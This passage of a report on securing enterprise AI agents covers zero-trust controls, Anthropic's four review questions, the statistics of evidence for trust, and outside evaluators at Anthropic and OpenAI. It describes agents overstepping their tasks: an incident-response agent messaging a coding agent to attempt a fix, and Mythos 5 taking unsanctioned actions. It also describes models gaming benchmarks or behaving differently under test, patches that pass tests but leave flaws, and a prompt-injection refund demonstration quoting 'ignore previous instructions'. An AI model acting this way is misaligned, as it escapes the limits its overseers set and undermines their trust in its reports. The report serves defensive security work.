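3. How much damage could it do if it were misaligned?
4. Can the company see what the agent does and tell its actions from the user's?

To answer the third question, Clinton multiplies how much the agent can reach by how serious the harm would be. The review is meant to find conditions under which the company could approve the agent.

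A hypothetical agent reads public reviews of a product and replies to them. Strangers write everything it reads, and its replies appear under the company's name. The worst likely result is an offensive reply, unless the agent can also reach customer records. If the security team's monitoring system receives a copy of every reply, the company will find out about problems quickly. These answers suggest keeping the agent away from customer records and having a person post its drafts. Anthropic would then try it with a small group, watch the logs and gradually give it to more people. Anthropic applied the same four questions to its own incident-response agent.

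OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests answering the third question by identifying the most serious result an agent can produce before somebody else has to make a decision. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. The approval limits what customers receive, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records and could leak them by another permitted route. A company therefore has to limit what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

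### Whose identity does the agent use?

Clinton places agents on a range according to the identity they use. At one end, an agent uses a service account, which belongs to no person and allows a single job, such as sorting support tickets. At the other end, an employee runs an agent with the employee's own credentials and is accountable for the result. In between, an agent uses a person's authority in systems that the person isn't watching, and it is unclear who should be accountable if something goes wrong.

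According to Clinton, everything Anthropic deploys is at one end of the range or the other. The example of the human end is Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but it increasingly runs in the cloud. An employee who starts a long task there and goes home is no longer watching it. The employee may still be formally accountable, but this case looks a lot like the middle of the range.

OpenAI recommends keeping the agent's identity separate even when the agent works for an employee. Each task gets a token that names both the agent and the person or system that started it, much like the delegation tokens described earlier. This approach makes the middle of Clinton's range easier to manage and is closer to the six agencies' advice.

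Even a perfect record of identities doesn't show that an action was part of the task. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a subscription to document-signing software that is about to lapse, so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. An employee would probably have checked with a manager, and ordinary software would have stopped because no rule covered the case. OpenAI's solution is to limit the agent to its assigned task and require separate approval for any new commitment.

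### The controls in Claude Cowork

Suppose a support team wants Cowork to read customers' emails and draft replies. An administrator turns on the connector for the email system, and each employee then authorizes access to their own account. If the administrator leaves the payroll connector off, the agent can't use it to reach payroll data.

The administrator can also remove individual actions from a connector, such as "send" and "delete", so that the support team's agent could only "read" and "draft". Clinton argues that an agent never attempts an action that isn't in its tool list. That is true of the connector, but an agent with a browser or a command line may be able to delete the same data another way. Clinton warns about this for two other Anthropic products, Claude for Chrome and Claude Code.

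The list of actions can also change after somebody has approved it. OpenAI notes that an update may add a "write" action to a connector that could previously only read, and advises companies to block new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

When Cowork runs remotely, it works in a temporary sandbox that never holds the connectors' credentials, as in the Anthropic design described earlier. All outgoing traffic must pass through a proxy that allows only listed destinations. Clinton considers this the strongest control against prompt injection, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction has nowhere to send the data. But if the list includes a public file-sharing site, an attacker can collect the data there.

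Clinton describes these protections for remote sessions. Cowork's desktop app can also directly access local files, the browser and the screen, so a company needs separate limits on what the app can reach on the employee's computer.

If an administrator sets it up, Cowork can send a record of every tool call to the company's security monitoring system, including the user, the details of the call and whether it succeeded. By default, the record also includes what employees typed, so a company should check its privacy rules before turning this on. As of July, Cowork's activity did not appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs, so a company that hadn't set up the separate record would have had trouble answering Clinton's fourth question.

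An administrator can turn off all connectors for every user at once, even during active sessions. They can also cut off one group or block only the actions that change data in one system. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent doesn't necessarily cancel credentials it has already passed to other services, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. A company should test both stopping agents and cancelling credentials before it needs to do either.

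All of these are product features, and Clinton gives no figures on how many customers use them or how many attacks they have stopped.

### Anthropic's white paper and its three tiers

Anthropic's white paper *Zero Trust for AI agents*, published in May 2026, sorts security controls into three tiers. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, but Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, and quotes a line from the paper that begins "Expect the Advanced tier to become Enterprise standard". Resilient Cyber also refers to Enterprise and Advanced tiers, so the paper almost certainly uses those names.

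"Advanced" is the middle tier in the announcement and the top tier in the paper, so a company that requires "Advanced" controls from a supplier should list the controls it means.

Foundation is the minimum for a small deployment, Enterprise is the target for most organisations, and Advanced is for cases such as national security, where a breach would be especially serious. The table simplifies part of Pomerium's summary.

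| | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identity and short-lived tokens | Digital certificates, which both sides of a connection present | Identity keys held in special hardware |
| Access | Fixed roles, with refusal by default | Rules that consider context, and temporary extra access | A new decision for every action, and access that ends with the work |
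| Isolation | Each service accepts only named callers | A sandbox for each agent | Hardware that protects data during processing |
| Records | Logs with a number for each request | Unalterable logs that follow work across agents | A full history of what happened |

The Foundation tier is strict in some respects. For example, it no longer accepts permanent passwords for programs, even if the company changes them regularly. Yet only the paper's top tier requires a new decision for every action, while the six agencies recommend one for each request without limiting that advice to high-risk organisations. The agencies' rule is better because even a small company can lose money if its agent keeps using an approval that should have expired, and the delays Shaw and Uchibeke measured for such checks were short.

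The paper's main principle is "least agency", which OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, also promotes. Resilient Cyber explains this as giving an agent only as much access and freedom to make decisions as its task requires. Narrow tools, such as Silverlock's posting tool, which accepts only a reference number, are one way to do this.

The paper also proposes asking whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Tedious obstacles may discourage a person, but an attacker's agent can keep trying. This is a good test, although attackers still have to pay for computing, so some tedious obstacles remain worthwhile.

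Its advice on emergencies is harder to follow. Pomerium quotes the recommendation to "automate the bookkeeping around incidents, not the decisions", which leaves people to decide when to contain an agent. But Pomerium also lists automatic containment among the Enterprise controls. OpenAI's compromise is workable. Software may take a few narrow containment steps that people have approved beforehand, and people decide serious or unclear cases. For instance, a company could let software suspend one agent's credentials but not shut down the payment system.

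### What critics say about the paper

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, an essay by a cyber security author, calls the paper "a commercial" because it names no authors and cites no sources. The essay also finds factual errors. The paper's history of zero trust goes from a 1994 doctoral thesis by Stephen Marsh straight to NIST's 2020 document, leaving out Saltzer and Schroeder's rules, Google's redesign of its network, and the analyst John Kindervag, who popularised the term "zero trust" in 2010.

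US civilian agencies had to meet a first set of zero trust objectives by 2024, while a 2027 date applies to 91 activities in the Defense Department. The paper says the US government requires all federal agencies to adopt zero trust by 2027, but according to the essay, no such deadline exists.

According to the essay, the security advice is still competent, and a mistake about a 1994 thesis doesn't make short-lived tokens less useful. The lack of sources is a bigger problem for the tiers. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic left per-agent sandboxes out of the Foundation tier because of evidence about attacks, their cost, or something else.

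*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* raises a different objection, warning that personal and coding agents give companies a false sense of security. Agents can still be dangerous even when they have proper identities and run in sandboxes.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells the agents that the paper teaches companies to secure. The paper adds tips about Claude Code to its explanations of established security practices. Pomerium has a similar interest, since it recommends its own access-control software for reaching the Advanced tier. Their advice may still be good, but a company should check it against the joint guidance, whose publishers don't sell agents.

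### Google's refund demonstration

In August 2026, Google published *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026), which demonstrates an attack on a customer-service agent that handles returns. The agent reads a customer's request, writes a short program to calculate any deduction, records the refund in the company's ledger and sends a receipt.

A customer whose order cost $149 tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000. The customer also asks it to run a program that prints the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys.

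Saboo and Dong don't rely on telling the model to refuse, because a prompt can fail. They put three controls outside the model:

| What somebody tries | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to record the 10,000-dollar refund | A gateway checks database updates against fixed rules | The gateway blocks the update |
| The agent runs a program that looks for secrets | A sandbox with no network access and a five-second limit | The program can't read the host's settings or send data out |
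| Someone changes a refund directly in the database | The agent's digital signature on the original entry | An audit finds that the entry and signature no longer match |

A deceived agent can sign a fraudulent 10,000-dollar refund with its own valid key, and the database will accept the signature. The signature proves which agent made the entry, which helps an investigator, but it doesn't prove that the amount was right.

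The gateway therefore has to stop the refund, and the sample rules in Google's article do so rather clumsily. The first check searches messages for suspicious phrases, but it would miss the customer's message in the same article. The list contains "ignore previous instructions" and "10,000.00", but the customer writes "ignore all previous instructions" and gives the amount without decimals.

The refund would fail at the next check, which blocks any update to an order that doesn't contain the text "149.00". But the check would also block a simple update recording a legitimate refund of 120 dollars, even though the agent's job includes working out deductions. It would also allow a refund of any amount if "149.00" appeared somewhere in the update. A real system should take the order total from the company's own records and compare it with the refund as a number.

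The code is only a demonstration, and its design is sounder than its sample rules. Saboo and Dong include a few automated tests but don't report how many attacks the controls stop or how many honest customers they block.

UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google's agent platform now compares each proposed tool call with the user's intent and with rules in plain language, instead of checking only for fixed phrases. Like the reasoning engine in Google's Beyond Zero, the platform can misjudge intent, so a limit on refunds should still be a fixed rule.

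### NIST is still working on rules for agents

NIST published its general design for zero trust in 2020, but its standards work on agents is at an early stage. In January 2026, its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited comments on agent security. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarised the replies in May in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*.

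In a separate project on identity, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked in February for comments on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration project. The demonstration would show companies how to combine the standards in a working system, which is less ambitious than writing a new standard but probably more useful in the short term.

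Also in February, NIST started a broader programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three aims: to support industry-led standards, encourage open-source protocols for agents, and advance research on agents' security and identity.

The most detailed rules may come from NIST's control overlays. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls for government computer systems, and an overlay selects and adapts the controls for one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. Both were still proposals when NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026, and the only outline available was a discussion draft from January for predictive AI.

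The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September directed US departments and agencies to use that term in place of "Artificial Intelligence", not because NIST has begun to regulate a new kind of machine. NIST renamed the project but left its earlier documents unchanged, so anyone looking for its work on agents has to search for both "AI agents" and "SI agents".

A company can't yet require suppliers to meet NIST's standard for agents, but it can require specific controls, such as a separate identity for each agent and credentials that expire when the task ends. It can also ask a supplier to turn off a running agent and show that the credentials it has already handed out stop working too.

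## What evidence should raise or lower a model's level of trust?

Suppose an agent corrects errors in a copy of a retailer's stock records, and a person checks each batch of corrections before it reaches the live system. After 3,000 batches without a serious error, the warehouse manager asks to drop the check. Dropping it would move the agent from contained work to unattended action on the illustrative four-level scale.

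The manager's evidence is a clean record in use. The company could also test the agent, look for an outside assessment of the model, or find out what researchers know about the model's internal workings.

### What 3,000 clean runs can show

If an agent fails in a share $p$ of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that still fits the record reasonably well, we can set that chance to 5%:

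$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million runs.

If an agent has had no failures in $n$ runs, the upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. An agent that has handled 200 old support messages without a serious error could still make one on up to 1.5% of similar messages. To show that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 runs, a company would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. At 500 batches a month, the stock agent would take 50 years to complete that many.

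Whether a limit of 0.1% on the rate of bad batches is good enough depends on the harm a bad batch could do. If one costs £20 to repair, the expected loss is at most about 2p per batch, which is less than almost any human check would cost. If one could cost £1 million, the expected loss could be as high as £1,000 per batch, and it makes more sense to limit what a batch can change than to wait for a longer record.

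The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only a share $d$ of failures, the limit rises to roughly $3/(dn)$. For example, if they notice one in ten, 3,000 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million runs.

### When the past runs are the wrong sample

Many runs may be repeats of the same run. If the 3,000 batches consisted of 30 kinds of batch, each repeated 100 times with the same result, they would contain only as much information as 30 runs, and the limit would be about 10%.

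New tasks are a bigger problem. If only 100 of the batches involved perishable goods, the limit for perishable goods is about 3%, however well the agent handled everything else. For a task it has never done, the record sets no limit.

A low average incident rate can also mislead. Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, but Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the four incidents as one problem with a supplier of tests, not as four independent failures.

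A failure rate doesn't mean much when someone is attacking the agent. Suppose one sentence in ten million makes the stock agent delete records. Ordinary use may never include that sentence, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. If the company lets the agent read suppliers' delivery notes, outsiders can write to it for the first time, and its clean record is almost no evidence of how it will respond to them.

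The calculation also fails if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. More runs don't help, because they only measure its behaviour in tests more precisely. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may adapt their behaviour to do well in evaluations. The stock agent's record has a similar weakness, because a person checked all 3,000 batches and the manager now wants to end those checks.

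### Tests can go looking for trouble

Tests let the company choose the situations the agent faces. It can give the stock agent a corrupted file, hide instructions in a product description, or make the task impossible, even if none of these has happened in six months of normal work. A failure is strong evidence because it shows that the agent can do the wrong thing. A pass is weaker evidence, especially if the model may have recognised the test.

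Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have often examined only the finished model, shortly before its release. It adds that some of the most serious risks may arise earlier, when the developer uses the model internally. Many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself.

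It is therefore better to test the whole agent rather than the model alone. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, makes this point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), noting that a weaker model with a better harness could outperform a stronger one.

Good results on alignment benchmarks call for particular caution. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the benchmarks.

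### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model as well as its output. This could eventually help them identify models that behave well only because they have noticed a test. Such a model may produce the same output as one that would behave well anyway, but researchers might find a difference in the calculations. A model's written reasoning is easier to examine, but it was an unreliable guide in the 2026 incidents.

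Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the extra help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire also plans to publish some findings.

Promoting an agent on this kind of evidence would be premature. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control, so researchers who find nothing wrong may not have known what to look for. But if they found signs that a model was hiding something, a company would have good reason to lower the model's level of trust before any failure occurred.

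### An upgrade at Anthropic

Anthropic's incident-response agent, described earlier, shows why a new model needs a new review. When a live system breaks, somebody has to open a chat channel, bring in the right people, look for the cause and document everything. Anthropic built the agent to do most of this, using logs that contained no personal information.

Clinton explains how the agent did on Anthropic's four questions:

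- It read only internal logs and messages, so an attacker would have needed an insider or a compromised account.
- It could post messages and create documents, but couldn't edit or delete anything or change permissions.
- The worst outcome the reviewers could construct was that mildly sensitive log lines would appear in a channel with restricted access.
- Every action went to the security monitoring system, where anything unexpected would show up within minutes.

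Soon after the switch to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the agent noticed during an incident that it had already found the cause in a stack trace, which lists what a program was doing when it failed. No human responder was there yet, and the agent reasoned that it had finished its assigned work and could try to fix the problem. It had no access to the code, so it sent a Slack message to a coding agent that did.

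Anthropic later used the logs to work out what had happened. Clinton concludes that the limits still worked, because the only step that resembled changing the live system needed a person's approval.

However, the original review treated Slack only as a place to post messages and missed that a coding agent was also reading them, so a message could start a code change. Clinton says the worst case is now a proposed code change that contains a line from the logs. That is still mild only because of the limits on the coding agent. If the coding agent could have released its own code, the upgrade would have given the incident-response agent a route into the live system without anyone changing a permission.

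Even if Opus 4 had handled 3,000 incidents without once messaging the coding agent, that would have been evidence only about Opus 4.

### Should a new version inherit trust?

Making every new version earn trust from the beginning would be safe but slow. The stock agent needed six months to complete 3,000 batches, and its developer may release a new model in less time than that. New versions are often better, but a company can't assume so, because GPT-6 Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models in simulated attacks.

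When a company replaces a model, it should separate evidence about the model from evidence about the controls around it. Suppose the company has confirmed that a gateway refuses any stock correction of more than 100 units. The gateway will apply the same rule to the new model, so access that is safe because of the gateway can mostly carry over. But a record of good judgement is evidence about the old version, so access that depends on that record should lapse.

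Controls that exist only in a prompt shouldn't carry over either. Clinton warns that smarter models make elaborate prompts obsolete, and that companies will lose any control that relied on those prompts. The company should also test the gateway again, because a more capable model may find a way around it that the old model missed.

One way to test a new version is to replay old tasks in an isolated copy of the system and list every action the new version takes that the old one never took. For the incident-response agent, this test would have revealed the request for a fix only if the copy had included a coding agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend varying whether other agents are present during tests. They also recommend keeping a way to return to an earlier, known-good version.

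### Rules for changing levels

The rules below are inferences from this evidence, not an established standard. They use the four illustrative levels described earlier.

| Event | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| A new agent | It starts at the lowest level where its work is useful | The owner of the data or system |
| A request for promotion | It rises one level, for one task, if it passes tests that include attacks and has enough clean runs of that task | A named person who doesn't benefit from the promotion |
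| An attempt to exceed a limit, or one serious failure | It falls to level 1 at once | Fixed code |
| A gradual decline | It falls a level when checked samples drop below a set minimum | Fixed code |
| 30 days at level 4 | The level lapses unless somebody renews it | Fixed code ends it, and a person may renew it |
| A new model version, prompt, tool or source of data, or a new agent it can contact | Levels 3 and 4 fall to level 2 until the agent passes new tests | Fixed code lowers the level, and a person may restore it |

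Whoever decides on a promotion can work out how many clean runs are enough by choosing an acceptable failure rate. If the company can tolerate one bad batch in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 clean runs. For a rate of one in a million, it would need about three million, so it should reduce the possible harm instead. A clean record should never be enough by itself, since it may not include any attacks.

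The minimum for checked samples addresses the flaw that Shihab and colleagues found, in which a slow decline never triggered a demotion. A company can keep the old version in service while it tests the new one, so that an upgrade doesn't interrupt work.

Demotion can be automatic because a mistaken demotion usually does little harm. If fixed code wrongly returns the stock agent to level 2, a person has to approve its drafts for a few days. A mistaken promotion can do as much damage as the new access allows. An automatic promotion rule is also easy to exploit, because a misaligned agent could behave well until it had completed the required number of runs. A person might be fooled too, but can ask whether those runs resembled the work the agent would do next.

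An attacker could exploit automatic demotion by planting text that leads a hospital's scheduling agent to attempt something forbidden. The demotion would then disrupt appointments. Stopping an agent halfway through a database change might also do more harm than letting it finish. The company therefore needs to decide beforehand how to leave unfinished work in a safe state and who will take over. The six agencies recommend both automatic restrictions after unexpected behaviour and designs that keep part of a system working when something fails. They would also bar agents from changing their own permissions, so that an agent cannot promote itself.

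### When the developer also sells the model

A developer usually knows more about its model than anyone else, but it also earns more when customers give the model more work. The customer knows what its agent can reach and has to deal with much of the damage if something goes wrong. The developer should therefore provide evidence, and the customer should set the level of trust. Clinton writes that accepting a risk is a job for people with the authority to accept it. At the retailer, that should include whoever is responsible for the stock records, not just the manager who wants to save time.

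A disagreement about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates the problem, although it concerned how much AI speeds up the company's research, not the trust levels of customers' agents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

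METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company has an obvious reason to underestimate its own models when it judges whether they have crossed a threshold it set.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

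Both companies began giving outside evaluators deeper access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. It states that evaluators need expertise and independence, so they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, and EconoTimes reports that their access is similar to the company's own risk assessment teams'. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support and fund such evaluators.

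METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that the redactions had affected its case, and Brinsa quotes its admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

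Evaluators can get deeper access to models without the public seeing more evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models. The companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors, including Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

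Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will cover training, tests and internal use, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Mowshowitz quotes a restriction that bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

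Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control of its report. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also say publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused.

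OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. Von Arx argues that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

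These limits make it harder to judge the evaluators themselves. Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Otherwise, outsiders can't easily tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

The ban on publishing results about internal models matters less to the retailer than to the public, because the retailer can buy only released models. A bigger problem for the retailer is that none of these assessors will test its stock agent with the retailer's own tools and data. If one of them finds serious misalignment in the underlying model, the retailer should lower the agent's level of trust immediately. A favourable report would be a reason for the retailer to begin its own tests, and it should keep the person checking the batches until the agent has passed those tests.

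## What can access limits not prevent?

Priya's company needs a printing firm for the next three years and asks an agent to compare Harlow Print with a rival. The agent is at the lowest of the four illustrative levels, so it can only read files and answer questions. It recommends the rival but leaves out a clause that lets the rival raise its prices by 10% a year. On a contract that starts at £120,000 a year, the clause costs the company £37,200 over three years.

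The policy engine had no grounds to refuse the agent's requests, because its rules cover who may do what to which resource, and the agent only read files that Priya could open. Access limits would have missed the omission whether it came from an honest mistake, hidden text in the rival's brochure, or misalignment. Anthropic warns in the announcement of its white paper that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing permissions they legitimately hold.

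Permitted actions can also combine to produce a result nobody meant to permit. *Anthropic’s Zero Trust Framework for AI Agents*, from the compliance software vendor Sprinto, points out that an agent can chain tools together to get results that no single tool would allow. Monitoring for malicious software finds none, because every command runs through an approved program with a valid credential.

### What helps against bad advice

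Companies have the same problem with employees. A locked filing cabinet doesn't stop an accountant from giving bad advice, so companies also use audits and second opinions. Access limits still affect what happens after the advice is given. Because the agent could only advise, a person had to sign the contract and had a chance to read it first.

The company can make that reading easier by having the agent fill in a fixed form, with a box for each contract's price, price rises and notice period. An empty box is easy to notice, and a clerk can check a full one against the contract in a minute. Asking the agent to cite a page for every claim isn't enough, because citations don't reveal what it left out.

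A small, steady bias is harder to catch. Suppose a purchasing agent's cost estimates are typically off by 5% in either direction, and they also lean 1% in favour of one supplier. No single report looks odd, but on £20 million of spending the lean could cost up to £200,000. The number of reports the company has to check against independent figures is roughly

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{5}{1}\right)^2 \approx 196,$$

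where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real bias. Checking 196 reports is affordable for a company that spends £20 million. But the method needs a right answer to compare with, and advice about strategy or a lawsuit may not have one for years.

### Code that runs with more authority than its author

A coding agent in an isolated workspace can't touch the live payment system. But if somebody merges its code into that system, the code runs with the system's permissions. Much the same happens when an accountant copies an agent's formula into the company's main spreadsheet, or when a more powerful agent acts on a less powerful agent's notes.

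Let $A(m)$ be what the model itself may do, and let $c_1, \dots, c_k$ be the people and programs that act on its output without checking it. The model's real reach is then

$$A(m) \cup A(c_1) \cup \dots \cup A(c_k).$$

A company that estimates the blast radius from $A(m)$ alone will underestimate it. Anthropic's reviewers made this mistake when they overlooked the coding agent that was reading Slack.

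The problem is practical, since an internal agent now writes more than half of the code submitted for review at Anthropic. The agent works on temporary machines, which protect the live systems only while it is writing the code. Of the safeguards that Clinton describes, only human review affects what the code can do afterwards.

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes from agents each week, one in 1,000 contains a serious hidden fault, and reviewers catch 80% of those faults. About ten serious faults a year still reach the live system. Reviewers make many errors when they are tired or rely on the same signals as the model, such as passing tests.

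In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious, complex flaws in real software. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Few repairs met that standard. Some repairs added code that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, and a hurried reviewer could easily approve them. The six cases were deliberately hard and the researchers work for the security company 1Password, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary code is wrong.

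It is best to apply least privilege to the finished program as well as to the agent that wrote it. OpenAI describes a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug. A file in the project contains instructions to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The project's rules block both changes, and the agent is allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it. OpenAI accepts that the agent could still propose something harmful.

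A company can also run the parser without network access or customer data, neither of which it needs. A bad fix that gets past the reviewer could then make the parser fail or produce wrong results, but it couldn't send anything out. The wrong results could still cause harm if a more powerful program relied on them, so that program should check what it receives.

The approval should also cover only the exact code that the reviewer read. Christodorescu and colleagues liken agents that pick up new instructions to web pages that load other people's scripts. Browsers can check that a script hasn't changed since the site's developer approved it, and a company can check an agent's code the same way.

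The policy engine is the clearest example of code that can't run with little authority. An agent that edits the policy engine can in effect change its own permissions, even if it can't edit the permission settings. The six agencies' rule that agents must not change their own permissions should therefore cover the code that enforces those permissions. If an agent writes any of that code, people who understand it should review every line.

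### Flaws in the enforcing software

Policy engines, gateways and sandboxes are software, and software has flaws. The hook in Shaw's tests, for instance, let calls through because it couldn't process very large numbers.

Access limits can fail when the commercial software that enforces them has flaws. Tailscale makes software that controls which machines on a private network may connect to each other. Companies install such software largely to stop an attacker who has taken over one device from controlling others. *Une seule machine piratée pourrait compromettre tout un réseau* (Claessens, 2026) reports that Tailscale confirmed in October that its remote login service had serious flaws. Such an attacker might have used them to control several servers.

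AI has made such flaws much easier to find. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the public catalogue of software flaws had gained more than 100,000 entries by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The figure comes from the security company VulnCheck, which believes researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI.

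*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites VulnCheck's estimate that attackers use only about 1.4% of these flaws, and adds that this share has stayed stable. But the total rose from 48,150 flaws in 2025 to 100,222 by 13 November 2026, so at 1.4% the number of exploited flaws would have doubled from about 670 to about 1,400.

Google counts far fewer exploited flaws, presumably because it uses a narrower definition, but its count is also rising. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about two thirds higher. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) concludes in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* that AI is changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The group's researchers told Greig that attackers may find it easier to use AI to study published fixes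 than to look for unknown flaws. If so, it becomes more dangerous for companies to delay updates.

Defenders could in principle use the same models to fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. But people are finding flaws faster than they are fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the public ledger of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with its strongest models. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

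The ledger may understate the number of fixes, since Anthropic updates it only occasionally. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with finding 442 catalogued flaws, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed, and reports that attackers have exploited only two of them. Some of the reports were also wrong. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. False reports also take time to check, and people at Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws by October.

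These figures cover all kinds of software, so they don't show how many flaws policy engines or sandboxes have. A company should still assume that the software enforcing its access limits has some unfixed flaws.

### Removing a path or slowing its use

Anthropic's question of whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious matters more when attackers, or misaligned agents, can try again cheaply. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

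$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If a control stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is about 1%. Over 10,000 attempts, at least one will almost certainly get through. If the path doesn't exist, no number of attempts will succeed.

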